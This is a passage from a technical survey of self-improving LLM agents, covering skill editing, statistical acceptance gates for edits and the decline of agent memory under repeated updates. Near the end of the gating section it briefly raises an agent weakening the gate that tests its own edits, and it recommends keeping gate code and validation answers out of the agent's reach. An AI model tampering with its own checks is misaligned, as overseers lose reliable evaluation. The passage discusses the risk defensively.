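In its default patch mode, the software applies the selected edits one by one and leaves the rest of the skill alone. It also has modes that rewrite the whole skill. In one, the optimizer first selects a few suggestions to guide the rewrite. Another produces full rewrites directly from groups of attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that limited edits beat uncontrolled rewriting, but their evidence is the row without an edit limit, and a run can apply unlimited patches without rewriting the document. They report no direct comparison of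 patching with rewriting.

Rewriting can do just as well when the text is short and the model sees all the evidence. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) studied the descriptions that help an agent choose the right tool. One rewrite based on every available training error improved a measure of correct tool choice by 4.45%. Up to ten rounds of refinement, each based on a sample of the errors, came within 0.2% of that. A tool description has few hidden rules to lose, but a long skill has more. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 30 rewrites of a long skill removed much of the experts' knowledge, but they were made without test results, so the damage cannot be attributed to rewriting alone.

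The stronger argument for patches is that they are easy to review and leave most of a tested document unchanged. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined for cost, the final skills came from only one to four accepted updates, which a developer can read in a minute.

### Prompt growth

Proposers mostly add text, so prompts tend to get longer. On AIME, SPLICE started with a prompt of a few lines in which the role, approach and example blocks were empty. It ended with a five-step method, a list of common mistakes and five worked examples. On BBH, the agent read 365 tokens per question with the original prompt and 1,325 with SPLICE's. *SkillOpt*, Microsoft's post introducing the system of that name, says loose revision makes skills "grow longer and drift with each rewrite".

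Acharya and colleagues define a penalty for growth. If L(x) is the length of prompt x and L(x₀) that of the starting prompt, the search maximizes

score − λ × max(0, L(x)/L(x₀) − 1),

where λ sets the price of extra length. With λ at 0.01, a prompt three times as long as the original loses 2 points, so it has to raise accuracy by more than that to win. A prompt shorter than the original gets no bonus. The penalty is relative, which makes it harsh on a search that starts from a nearly empty prompt.

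They set λ to zero in every experiment they report, so the penalty remains untested. They prove that the penalty can lower expected accuracy by at most λ times the relative growth in length of the best unpenalized prompt. In the example above, if that prompt is three times the original length, the loss is at most 2 points.

SkillOpt has no length penalty, yet its finished skills in the six runs examined for cost had between 379 and 1,995 tokens. The limited number of accepted updates may have been enough to keep them short. Deletion may also matter over longer runs. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that results clearly worsened when an editing model could no longer merge and prune sections. That system trains its editing model, so the result is only indirect evidence for agents with fixed weights. *SkillProx* (2026) tries to prevent growth by instructing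 its editing model to prefer extending or merging a section to creating a new one. It also moves specific procedures into separate files that the agent loads only when needed.

A shorter prompt does not always make an agent cheaper to run. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) states its main result in its title, while *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) reports more varied results. One skill for office documents was cut to 10.7% of its length and still passed every check. In a spreadsheet task, however, the agent with the shorter skill used more tokens because it had to work out information that the longer version contained. A penalty on the total cost of a task would count those extra tokens, but a penalty on prompt length would still reward the shorter skill. Either penalty could lead to the removal of a rule that matters only in rare cases if no validation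 example depends on it, so critical rules of that kind are good candidates for freezing.

### When small edits fail

Limiting the size of an edit doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis, which is more likely when a weak model acts as its own critic. In *Rep2Skill*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SkillOpt with the small model Qwen3-4B as both agent and critic. The success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 22.6% to 46.5%. On WebShop's shopping tasks, it fell from 13.7% without a skill to 11.7% with one, a drop within the variation between runs.

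They then helped the critic find where each attempt went wrong by training a separate program to learn how the model's internal state normally develops during successful attempts. The program flagged the turns that departed most from this pattern. Success rose to 58.2% on ALFWorld and 16.3% on WebShop. This method requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not offer. Using a stronger critic is simpler. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 as the optimizer with the smaller model that was doing the tasks, SkillOpt kept between 56% and 74% of its gain.

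The critic also has to identify the right kind of fault. If a rule is correct but the agent never loaded the skill that contains it, rewriting the rule changes nothing. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing sports data, therefore assigns each fault to a layer before proposing an edit. It adds content to a skill whose rules are incomplete, but changes the activation conditions of a skill that the agent failed to retrieve. SkillOpt has an optional setting for cases where the agent had a valid rule and ignored it, in which the optimizer adds a reminder in a separate section and leaves the rule unchanged.

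Other faults need several changes at once. Suppose a prompt's approach block tells the agent to answer first and explain afterwards, and its examples do the same, but reasoning first would work better. If an edit changes only the approach block or only the examples, the two contradict each other and the score drops. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore reject either change.

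When a repair requires changes to two blocks, SPLICE can sometimes complete it, because its reserved place may keep the half-repaired prompt long enough for the second edit to be made. SkillOpt can make both changes in one update if its budget is at least two edits, but its ranking step might select only one. If either block is frozen, neither method can complete the repair, and a person has to decide whether to unfreeze the block.

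A search that is stuck this way looks the same as one that has finished, since in both cases new prompts stop outperforming the ones they were edited from. A builder who suspects the search is stuck can save the current version, allow one full rewrite of the editable text, and test the result the same way as any other edit.

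## Testing an edit before keeping it

The simplest acceptance gate runs the old and new versions on a set of validation tasks and keeps the edit if the score rises. SkillOpt uses this rule, which *SAGE* (2026) describes as the usual one for agents that edit a skill document. In the earlier library example, a rise from 38 to 41 correct answers out of 60 was enough to keep the edit, but it is weak evidence that the new skill is better. If both skills gave the agent a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the new one would still score at least three questions higher nearly a third of the time.

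### Lucky edits

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 validation tasks, and the system tries 20 edits that do not change that chance. If the gate reruns both versions for every comparison, each useless edit passes 46% of the time, so the system keeps about nine of the 20. A harmful edit that lowers the agent's chance to 55% still passes 27% of the time.

The gate can instead store the current version's score and run only the edited version. It then accepts only about two of the 20 useless edits, because each lucky score becomes the score the next edit must beat. But the recorded score climbs to about 73% on average, while the agent still solves 60% of tasks. The same bias, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, inflates the winner's score when a search picks the best of many agents. The inflated record then keeps out real improvements. If the record is 36 of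 50, an edit that raises the agent's true success rate to 70% has only about a one in three chance of scoring the 37 or more it needs.

A larger validation set reduces the exaggeration but does not keep out useless edits. With 300 tasks and both versions rerun, an edit with no effect passes 48% of the time, slightly more often than before, because ties are rarer.

### How many examples a gate needs

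Acharya and colleagues work out how many examples a gate would need if it scored every candidate afresh at each step. SPLICE's beam holds W prompts and each produces k edited versions, so each step compares at most W(1+k) candidates. The gate needs enough examples that the best prompt's true score has less than a small probability d of falling by more than e in one step.

1. The search can lose that much only if a prompt whose true score is more than e lower measures at least as well as the best one. The errors in the two measurements must then add up to more than e.
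2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its true value, caps the probability of this at exp(−ne²/c) for n examples. Here c is 1 if each prompt has its own examples and 2 if they share a batch.
3. Any of the candidates could be the lucky one, so the total probability is at most W(1+k) × exp(−ne²/c).
4. Setting this to d and solving for n gives

n ≥ (c/e²) × ln(W(1+k)/d).

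With W = 4, k = 3 and d = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 320, or about 5.77.

| Largest acceptable drop | Examples needed, separate batches | Examples needed, shared batch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 145 | 289 |
| 10 points | 577 | 1,154 |
| 5 points | 2,308 | 4,615 |
| 1 point | 57,684 | 115,367 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of candidates increases it by only 12%. The 5% risk applies to a single step. Keeping it at 5% over a run of 20 steps, with a tolerance of 5 points and separate batches, would take about 3,500 examples per step.

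SPLICE's own training batches had 10, 64 or 216 examples, so only the largest met even the 20-point requirement. But the formula assumes the worst case, which for a shared batch is two prompts that disagree on every example. Versions that differ by one edit usually agree on most examples, so comparing them on the same tasks can be much more precise than the formula implies. Even so, a gate with 50 or 100 tasks can rarely confirm a gain of a few points.

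### Why stored scores hide a decline

SPLICE keeps each prompt's first validation score because its batches were too small to rescore prompts reliably. The best recorded score therefore cannot fall, even if the search switches to a worse prompt. Suppose a prompt has a true score of 65% and a recorded score of 65%, and an edited version with a true score of 60% scores 70% by chance. The search replaces the better prompt with the worse one and logs a five-point gain. Rescoring would probably expose the mistake, but it would also risk losing the best prompt at every step.

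Reusing the same validation examples also lets the search gradually adapt to them, because later prompts descend from those that happened to do well on these examples. On SPLICE's sentiment task, if the researchers had fixed all the candidates in advance, the theory would have guaranteed that every recorded score was within 10.3 points of the true one. Allowing for adaptation, the best guarantee they can prove is wider than 24 points, which is more than any lead they report over another method. Their final test scores avoid this problem, because the test examples played no part in the search.

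### Counting wins and regressions

A total score also hides which tasks changed. An edit that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 10 raises the score by two, exactly like an edit that fixes two and breaks none. SAGE, a gate published in September 2026, therefore runs both versions on the same tasks and counts the wins, w, where only the new version succeeds, and the regressions, l, where only the old one does. It keeps an edit that meets three conditions:

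- w − λl is above zero, where λ is at least 1 and sets how heavily a regression counts against a win.
- The wins are too numerous to put down to chance.
- The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the agent could already solve.

For the second condition, SAGE calculates the probability of getting at least w wins among the w + l tasks that changed, if each had a λ/(1+λ) chance of being a win. When λ is 1, each changed task is treated as a fair coin flip. Then five wins and three regressions give a probability of 0.36, so the edit fails a 5% test, while eight wins and no regressions give 0.004, so it passes. Seven wins and one regression pass when λ is 1 (0.035) but fail when λ is 2 (0.20). The gate becomes the same as SkillOpt's when λ, the significance threshold and the cap on broken tasks are all set to 1.

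The researchers tested the gate by leaving SkillOpt's optimizer unchanged and giving both systems the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. They used four open models and five test sets. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4, where the regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks:

| Test set | Regression rate, SkillOpt's gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, SkillOpt's gate | Final score, SAGE |
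|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.9 | 45.1 |
| Research mathematics | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.6 | 51.2 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.6 | 72.9 |

SAGE had the lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test set and tied in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. Paired counting without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

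The lower regression rates partly follow from the gate's design, because it rejects edits that break too many tasks. The final scores are better evidence. A gate that only rejects edits can still raise the final score, since every later edit builds on what it kept. But the results give one score per combination, with no spread over repeated runs and no score for the starting skill, so it is hard to tell how much SAGE improved the skills and how much it only avoided damaging them. The researchers also tuned the gate's three settings on held-out data, while SkillOpt's gate has no settings to tune.

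The significance test limits the error in each comparison. SAGE reuses its validation tasks throughout a run, so nothing limits the number of bad edits in total. The test also requires tasks scored as pass or fail.

### Rules against regressions

Other systems try to stop regressions without a significance test. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model improve its own harness using two sets of tasks. The model sees failures from the first set and proposes several edits. It doesn't see the second set, which is used only to test the edits. An edit passes if the number of successes rises on at least one set and doesn't fall on either, usually counted over two attempts at each task.

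They ran the system with three models on three test sets, starting from a minimal harness. The success rate rose on both the visible and hidden tasks in all nine combinations. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% overall. The smallest gain on hidden tasks was from 48.5% to 50.0%, with the same model on SWE-bench Verified, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The hidden tasks are not an independent test, because the gate used them to choose edits, but luck is very unlikely to explain gains as large as the one on AppWorld.

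The rule has two gaps. First, it compares totals, so an edit can break five tasks and fix five others without lowering the total. Second, when several edits pass in the same round, the published procedure merges them without comparing the merged harness with the old one. If two of the edits conflicted and lowered the score, that lower score would become the standard for the next round. Zhang and colleagues report that no adopted harness declined on either set, so this did not happen in their runs. ELITE checks its merged agent, but only to see whether it works at all.

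*HarnessX* has a nominally stricter rule, that an edit must not break any task the agent has solved before. A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. In one run, the system tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow a telecom company's rules more often in customer-service conversations. In each of five consecutive rounds, the system added another reminder to the agent's instructions, and each edit met this rule. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by the fourth round, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The sixth reminder also passed, and compliance fell to 80.7%. The system's critic had flagged that all five earlier edits were of the same kind, but it approved the sixth because the earlier ones had mostly done what it predicted.

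Allowing two attempts at each task hid the accumulating damage. If an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 95% to 70%, at least one of two attempts still succeeds 91% of the time. Each reminder could therefore make many tasks less reliable without making any of them visibly fail.

The system recovered by the ninth round, after it replaced the accumulated reminders with a structural change. Another run under the same rule, with GPT-5.4 on 103 general research questions, did not recover. Its score peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. When the system instead kept several harnesses and sent each group of questions to the one with the best record on that group, the score ended at 87.4%. That figure is probably too high, because the same 103 questions guided both the edits and the choice of harness.

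A gate can catch this kind of decline by comparing the current version with an older saved one every few edits. Suppose six edits each lower the score by two points. Each drop is hard to detect alone, but together they total 12 points. The number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, so detecting a 12-point drop takes about a thirty-sixth as many examples as detecting a two-point drop. In the telecom run, a comparison with the fourth-round version could have revealed the decline before the sixth reminder.

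### What the theories guarantee

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask when a gate can promise that an agent really improves on its users' tasks. They split the effect of an edit into two parts. If Z is the share of runs in which the current agent fails,

overall gain = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on tasks the agent already handles),

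where L is Z times the average gain on the tasks it fails. A task that the agent solves only sometimes counts partly in each group. If the size of the change on tasks it already handles averages no more than δ, the overall gain is at least L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit raises its success rate on those tasks by 20 points. This adds 8 points to its overall success rate. If its success rate on the other 60% changes by 5 points on average, that change lowers the overall rate by at most 3 points, so the net gain is at least 5 points.

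A real gate has only estimates of these quantities. It therefore requires the estimated L to reach a threshold τ and the estimated change on handled tasks to stay within δ. It also requires a positive margin after allowing for an error ε in each estimate:

margin = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

In the example, with τ at 8 points, errors of 2 points in each estimate cut the guaranteed gain from 5 points to 1.7. Errors of 3 points leave no guaranteed gain, so the gate has to reject the edit.

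Cai and colleagues prove an upper limit, which depends on the validation data, on the probability of adopting an edit whose true gain is below its margin. If these limits add up to 5% over a run, the agent's total gain has a 95% probability of being at least the sum of the margins. The proofs assume that the reward measures what users want, that the validation tasks come from the same unchanging source as users' tasks, and that the gate collects new reference data after each adoption. If users' tasks change over time, the guarantee shrinks by the size of the change.

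The guarantee applies only to the average, so an edit may still harm a small group of tasks. The gate also cannot approve any edit once the agent is good enough. For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, δ is 5 points and the combined measurement error is 6 points, the gate can never show that a gain outweighs the possible loss. A second rule can certify improvements beyond that point because it uses each edit's measured losses instead of a worst-case assumption.

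A gate also cannot produce good edits. If each proposal independently has a 5% chance of being good enough, 20 proposals will include at least one good enough edit 64% of the time.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a different danger, that an agent may become so flexible that it can fit any validation set by chance. Its example is a program that fits a curve to data and is allowed to keep adding terms. With each extra term, the curve fits the existing data at least as well as before, so each edit looks reasonable. If there is no limit on the number of terms, the curve can eventually fit random labels.

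They measure flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of programs can label in every possible way. Here the family includes every program the agent could become under its own rule for editing itself. They prove that an agent can reliably learn from a finite amount of data from any source if and only if the VC dimension of this family has a fixed upper limit.

Their gate therefore accepts a new version only if it belongs to a family of limited flexibility that the designer fixed in advance and its error on the validation set is at least 2ε + τ lower than the current version's. The 2ε allows for a measurement error of ε in each of the two versions. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, however many edits the agent tests on the same validation set. This also limits how many edits the gate can accept. If the agent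 starts with an error of 40%, the best possible version has an error of 10%, and τ is 5 percentage points, the gate can accept at most six edits.

This result assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, thresholds set before anyone looks at the validation data, and a learner that finds the version with the fewest training errors among those available to it. Wang and colleagues address how much data is needed but not how much computing time. The limit on flexibility is the hardest part to apply, because flexibility is difficult to measure for an agent made of prompts and code.

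A crude substitute is to count the possible versions. If there are N of them, fixed in advance, a validation set keeps every measured score within ε of its true value with probability 1 − d when

n ≥ ln(2N/d) / (2ε²).

In the earlier example of a prompt with five blocks and ten possible texts for each, N is 100,000. With ε at 5 points and d at 5%, about 3,000 examples are enough. If the agent may instead write any prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the same formula gives about 2.3 million.

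Limiting the form of edits lets one validation set support many more decisions. A free-form system can get similar assurance by using new tasks for each decision, because a fair test on tasks that played no part in writing the edit is valid whatever form the edit takes.

### Choosing a gate

The last three columns give the approximate chance that an edit passes each rule, using the same kind of calculation as for the lucky edits. The calculation assumes an agent that solves 60% of tasks, with both versions attempting each task once. The middle rule is from Self-Harness, applied to two equal halves of the tasks. The paired test is from SAGE, with λ at 1, a 5% threshold and no cap on broken tasks.

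| Rule | Tasks | No effect | Costs 5 points | Gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score rises | 50 | 46% | 27% | 83% |
| Neither half falls, one rises | 50 | 30% | 16% | 66% |
| Paired test | 50 | 3% | 1% | 21% |
| Total score rises | 300 | 48% | 10% | 99% |
| Neither half falls, one rises | 300 | 27% | 4% | 94% |
| Paired test | 300 | 4% | under 1% | 79% |

Each of the three rules takes 100 runs per edit with 50 tasks and 600 with 300 tasks. On a small set, the paired test rejects nearly all bad edits but also rejects four out of five substantial improvements. On a large set, it misses only about one in five. The table omits HarnessX's rule because its results depend heavily on how reliably the agent repeats its successes. If success on each task is partly luck, at least one previously solved task will often fail by chance, and the rule will reject good edits along with bad ones.

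A builder can save runs by testing in two stages. Each edit is first tried on 50 tasks, and only edits that raise the total score go on to a paired test on 300 new tasks. About 2% of useless edits and 65% of edits with a 10-point gain pass both stages. Testing a useless edit takes about 375 runs on average instead of 600.

How strict the gate should be depends on which mistake is easier to undo, keeping a bad edit or rejecting a good one. If the system can restore any earlier version, a bad edit does less harm, and a lenient gate lets the agent try more ideas. If the new version goes straight to users, or later edits will build on it for months, it is usually better to miss some improvements than to keep a bad edit. The agent can propose a rejected edit again, preferably with new validation tasks so that it does not get repeated chances to pass the old ones by luck.

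A gate can make free-form proposals safe to try. If the new version runs on a copy, in an environment where it cannot do damage, a bad rewrite that fails the test wastes only the test run. The gate protects only the behaviour that the tests cover. Limiting the form of edits does not replace a gate, because a small edit can be as wrong as a large one. The telecom reminders were short, similar and easy to read, but together they made the agent worse.

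The guarantee in Wang and colleagues holds only if the agent cannot weaken the gate, and an agent that gains from passing edits may have reason to weaken it. The gate's code, thresholds and validation tasks should therefore be stored where the agent has no write permission, and the answers to those tasks where it has no read permission.

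## Keeping memory useful as experience accumulates

A gate that takes hundreds of test runs can check an occasional edit to a prompt or program, but it is too slow for an agent that changes its memory after every task. Many memory systems keep each change without checking it. In several recent experiments, memory helped at first but became less useful as the agent kept updating it, and some agents ended up doing worse than they did with no memory.

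An agent can remember its experience as records or as lessons. Episodic memory keeps unaltered records of past tasks, including the agent's actions, the results it received and whether it succeeded. Consolidation rewrites those records into shorter, general lessons. A lesson takes less space and may apply to tasks that look different, but it is a guess, because a record usually shows whether the whole attempt succeeded and the model has to infer which actions mattered.

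### Four ways to update a memory

Suppose the research agent from the library example answers 1962 when the correct year is 1911, because the page it relied on gave the year the current building opened. The agent already has a dozen notes in memory, including one to trust a library's own website for dates. There are four ways to add the new experience to its memory.

| Method | What happens after the task | Main risk |
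|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole memory | A model reads the old notes and the new record, then writes a fresh set of notes | Any old note can change or disappear |
| Edit entries | A model changes, merges or deletes single notes, such as the one about websites | A note can lose the condition that made it correct |
| Only add entries | A model adds a note about buildings and leaves the rest alone | Duplicates and contradictions pile up |
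| Keep raw records | The harness stores the searches, the pages and the answer | The records outgrow what the model can read at once |

Many systems mix these methods, for instance by adding entries most of the time and merging duplicates now and then.

### A memory that collapsed in one update

A model that rewrites its whole memory can lose most of it in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports a case from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. After 60 updates on AppWorld, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes. The paper describes only one case in detail, so it is unclear how often a rewrite goes this badly.

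Their own system, ACE, never rewrites the whole memory. It stores numbered items, each with one strategy, fact or common mistake, and counts how often the agent found each item helpful or harmful. An update has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. A critic reads the attempt and extracts lessons, refining them over as many as five rounds.
3. Another model call turns the lessons into a few new items.
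4. Ordinary code adds the items and updates the counts. It also compares items by meaning and merges near-duplicates.

If the memory reaches a size limit, ACE merges or removes old and unhelpful items.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role, ACE raised the average of four AppWorld scores from 42.4% to 59.4%. The prompt optimizer GEPA reached 46.4%, and filling the prompt with worked examples reached 46.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested ACE without the small additions on the easier AppWorld tasks. That version averaged 56.9%, compared with 70.3% for full ACE and 53.3% with no memory. The small additions therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the gain on those tasks.

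ACE still depends on good feedback. On a task of labelling items in financial reports, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when the critic had the correct answers, but only to 71.1% when it did not. When ACE learned during the test, again without answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Occasional bad lessons did less harm. When the researchers had the critic write harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the starting level, to 66.7%, only when the critic did so at every step.

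### Correct solutions, worse memory

ACE's results on financial reports might suggest that memory fails mainly because the feedback is poor. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also fails when the experience is good. They generated puzzles in the ARC format from six families and seven transformations. The family determines which objects in the grid to change, such as the largest, and the transformation determines how to change them, such as by recolouring. Because they knew each puzzle's family, they could see when a model drew a single lesson from puzzles in different families.

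Their best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model correct solutions to these puzzles and had it write lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved 18 of the puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, over ten rounds, it solved only 10, or 53%. (The paper's abstract reverses the figure and gives 54% as the failure rate.)

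The fall from 100% to 53% overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model may fail a puzzle it solved before even if nothing has changed. Over ten repeats, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons written all at once and 55.8% with lessons updated after each puzzle, a gap of 14 points compared with 42 in the original run.

In a larger test, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, its average fell from 58.5% to 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten. By then, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. The starting average may be slightly high because the same runs seem to have been used to select the puzzles, but the 20-point drop is about four times the usual variation between runs.

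Prompt length does not explain the decline. Padding the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### Which part of the update does the damage

An update can lose information in three ways. The model may omit something when it first writes a lesson, earlier lessons may bias how it interprets new experience, or repeated edits may degrade a good lesson. To separate these causes, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and varied only what it could see or do during an update. After 400 updates, they tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

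| What an update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records | 76.6% |

The results for no memory, rewriting and raw records are averages of ten runs. The other three appear to come from single runs, with a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between 43.2% and 50.0% could therefore be due to chance, but the larger differences are more reliable.

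The table only partly supports the researchers' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting gained 7 points when the model could only add lessons and 21 when it could also delete them. Hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20 points over only adding, so their influence on new lessons may matter as much as rewriting.

Hiding earlier lessons is useful in an experiment but not in a working agent, because a model that cannot see what it has already written repeats itself. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them produced almost five times as many entries as showing them, and the memory overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Hiding the lessons also no longer improved accuracy. Adding and deleting entries still worked well, with 66.0% accuracy.

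Raw records may have an advantage partly because they contained working code. When the records described the solutions in prose instead, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons written without seeing earlier ones. The remaining gap between lessons and records may therefore be due more to losing the code than to poor summarizing.

### How lessons go wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also read the memories and found three common faults.

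One problem is that models can group experiences wrongly. Before a model can draw a general lesson, it has to recognize which experiences are alike. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate every batch of eight puzzles, it often merged different families into one lesson. When it could keep records instead, it needed to see 568 puzzles before it had stored examples of all six families. Larger batches helped, probably because the model could compare more examples before deciding what they had in common. Accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update, compared with 43.2% with one.

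Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, one lesson suggested using a lighter, fire source or oven to change the state of a substance, which makes sense for melting but is wrong for freezing. In WebShop, one entry told the agent to keep opening more pages of results until it found a suitable item, without explaining what counted as suitable or when to stop. The researchers deleted that entry and left the other seven unchanged. After the deletion, the agent using GPT-5.4-mini clicked to another page 181 times instead of 421 and completed 14 of 50 purchases correctly instead of 7. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 23 correctly instead of 18. Each test ran only once, but the drop in page changes is consistent with the fault in the entry.

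The third fault is overfitting. When the model repeatedly updated its memory on puzzles from one family, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the puzzles it had seen rather than the method for solving them.

Consolidation does not always distort a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson about desk lamps through repeated consolidation in ALFWorld. The lesson gained support from new tasks and became more general, while the details of individual episodes faded. This is only one case, but it illustrates what consolidation should do.

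### Agents that manage their own memory

A fixed update procedure might be the cause, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave a general coding agent full control of its memory, letting it inspect, revise or delete anything. They tested four models on 50 puzzles as the memory developed.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
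| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models peaked early and then declined, and by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 did better than it had without memory. Measuring the decline from each model's peak exaggerates it, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The two weaker models' 22-point drops are less likely to be due to luck.

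GEPA found a prompt that repaired some of the damage in a memory that had gone through ten rounds of updates, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt worked by telling the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

The researchers also recommend letting the agent decide when to consolidate. Given the choice, it kept mostly raw records, which supplied nearly all the benefit of its memory. But in the ten-run averages after 400 steps, letting it choose worked better than forcing it to consolidate only when it received one puzzle at a time (49.0% against 43.2%). With 8 or 32 puzzles per update, forced consolidation did better, by 8.0 and 3.6 points respectively. The amount the agent consolidates at once may matter more than whether it chooses when to consolidate.

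### Do ACE's lessons beat raw records?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that ACE's small additions prevent collapse, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that its memory could still decline. With GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, ACE's score after 400 steps was 50 points below its peak, and with Claude Sonnet 5 it was 10 points below. All seven memory systems they tested declined in at least one setting.

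They also compared ACE with putting all the records in the prompt, after a model had summarized each one separately without merging them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, including results for a version of ACE that learned without correct answers and one that had them.

| Test set and model | No memory | All records | ACE without answers | ACE with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
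| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 76 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 57 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 60 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 85 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 56 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 83 |

ACE's lessons outperformed the records in two of the seven rows, both on AppWorld. Some of the AppWorld differences may be noise. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ACE scored 14 points lower with the correct answers than without them. On ALFWorld, the records always outperformed the better version of ACE, by 5 to 21 points. ALFWorld has only six types of household task, so an old record often contains most of the solution to a new task. AppWorld's tasks vary more, which probably makes general rules about using the apps more valuable.

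The two studies differ in several other ways. The original ACE study used a different model and compared ACE with worked examples rather than the agent's own records. It also went through its 90 training tasks up to five times, and the additional passes raised the average score from 56.8% to 59.4%. Five passes amount to as many as 450 updates, about the same number as in the later study, so the number of updates alone cannot explain why scores improved in one study and declined in the other. The later study measured decline from the best score reached along the way, while the original reported results after training. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

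ACE avoids the damage from rewriting the whole memory, and its own tests show a large benefit from that. But the lessons it adds can still be wrong, and an agent that keeps only its lessons cannot check them.

### Linking lessons to records

An agent can also store both lessons and the records they came from. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping links to the supporting evidence when consolidating memories. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, which does this. For each past attempt, a model writes at most three lessons and a short explanation of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson states when it applies and links to the explanation and the full record. The system never edits or deletes a lesson.

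On a new task, the agent starts with all the lessons. It is instructed to open the original record when a lesson lacks necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson. Across eight test suites, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the lessons and links to the original records.

Memory can also make an agent fail tasks that it usually solves. Lee and colleagues found that the agent failed such tasks in 6.5% of attempts with lessons alone and 4.5% with links. By comparison, an agent without memory failed 9.7% of such tasks when it tried them again. They also examined 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases.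 In 86 others it was valid, but the agent used it in the wrong situation or misunderstood it.

The researchers built the memory once and froze it before the tests, so they did not measure whether WikiTrace avoids a decline over hundreds of updates. Keeping every lesson would eventually make the list too long to read in full. The results do suggest that lessons can be very useful when a model writes them from a single record and does not revise them.

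### When memory has a fixed size

Memory kept in a prompt cannot grow forever. When a memory has a maximum size, unlike EvoFSM's pool of past experience, the agent must decide what to drop, often before it knows what it will need.

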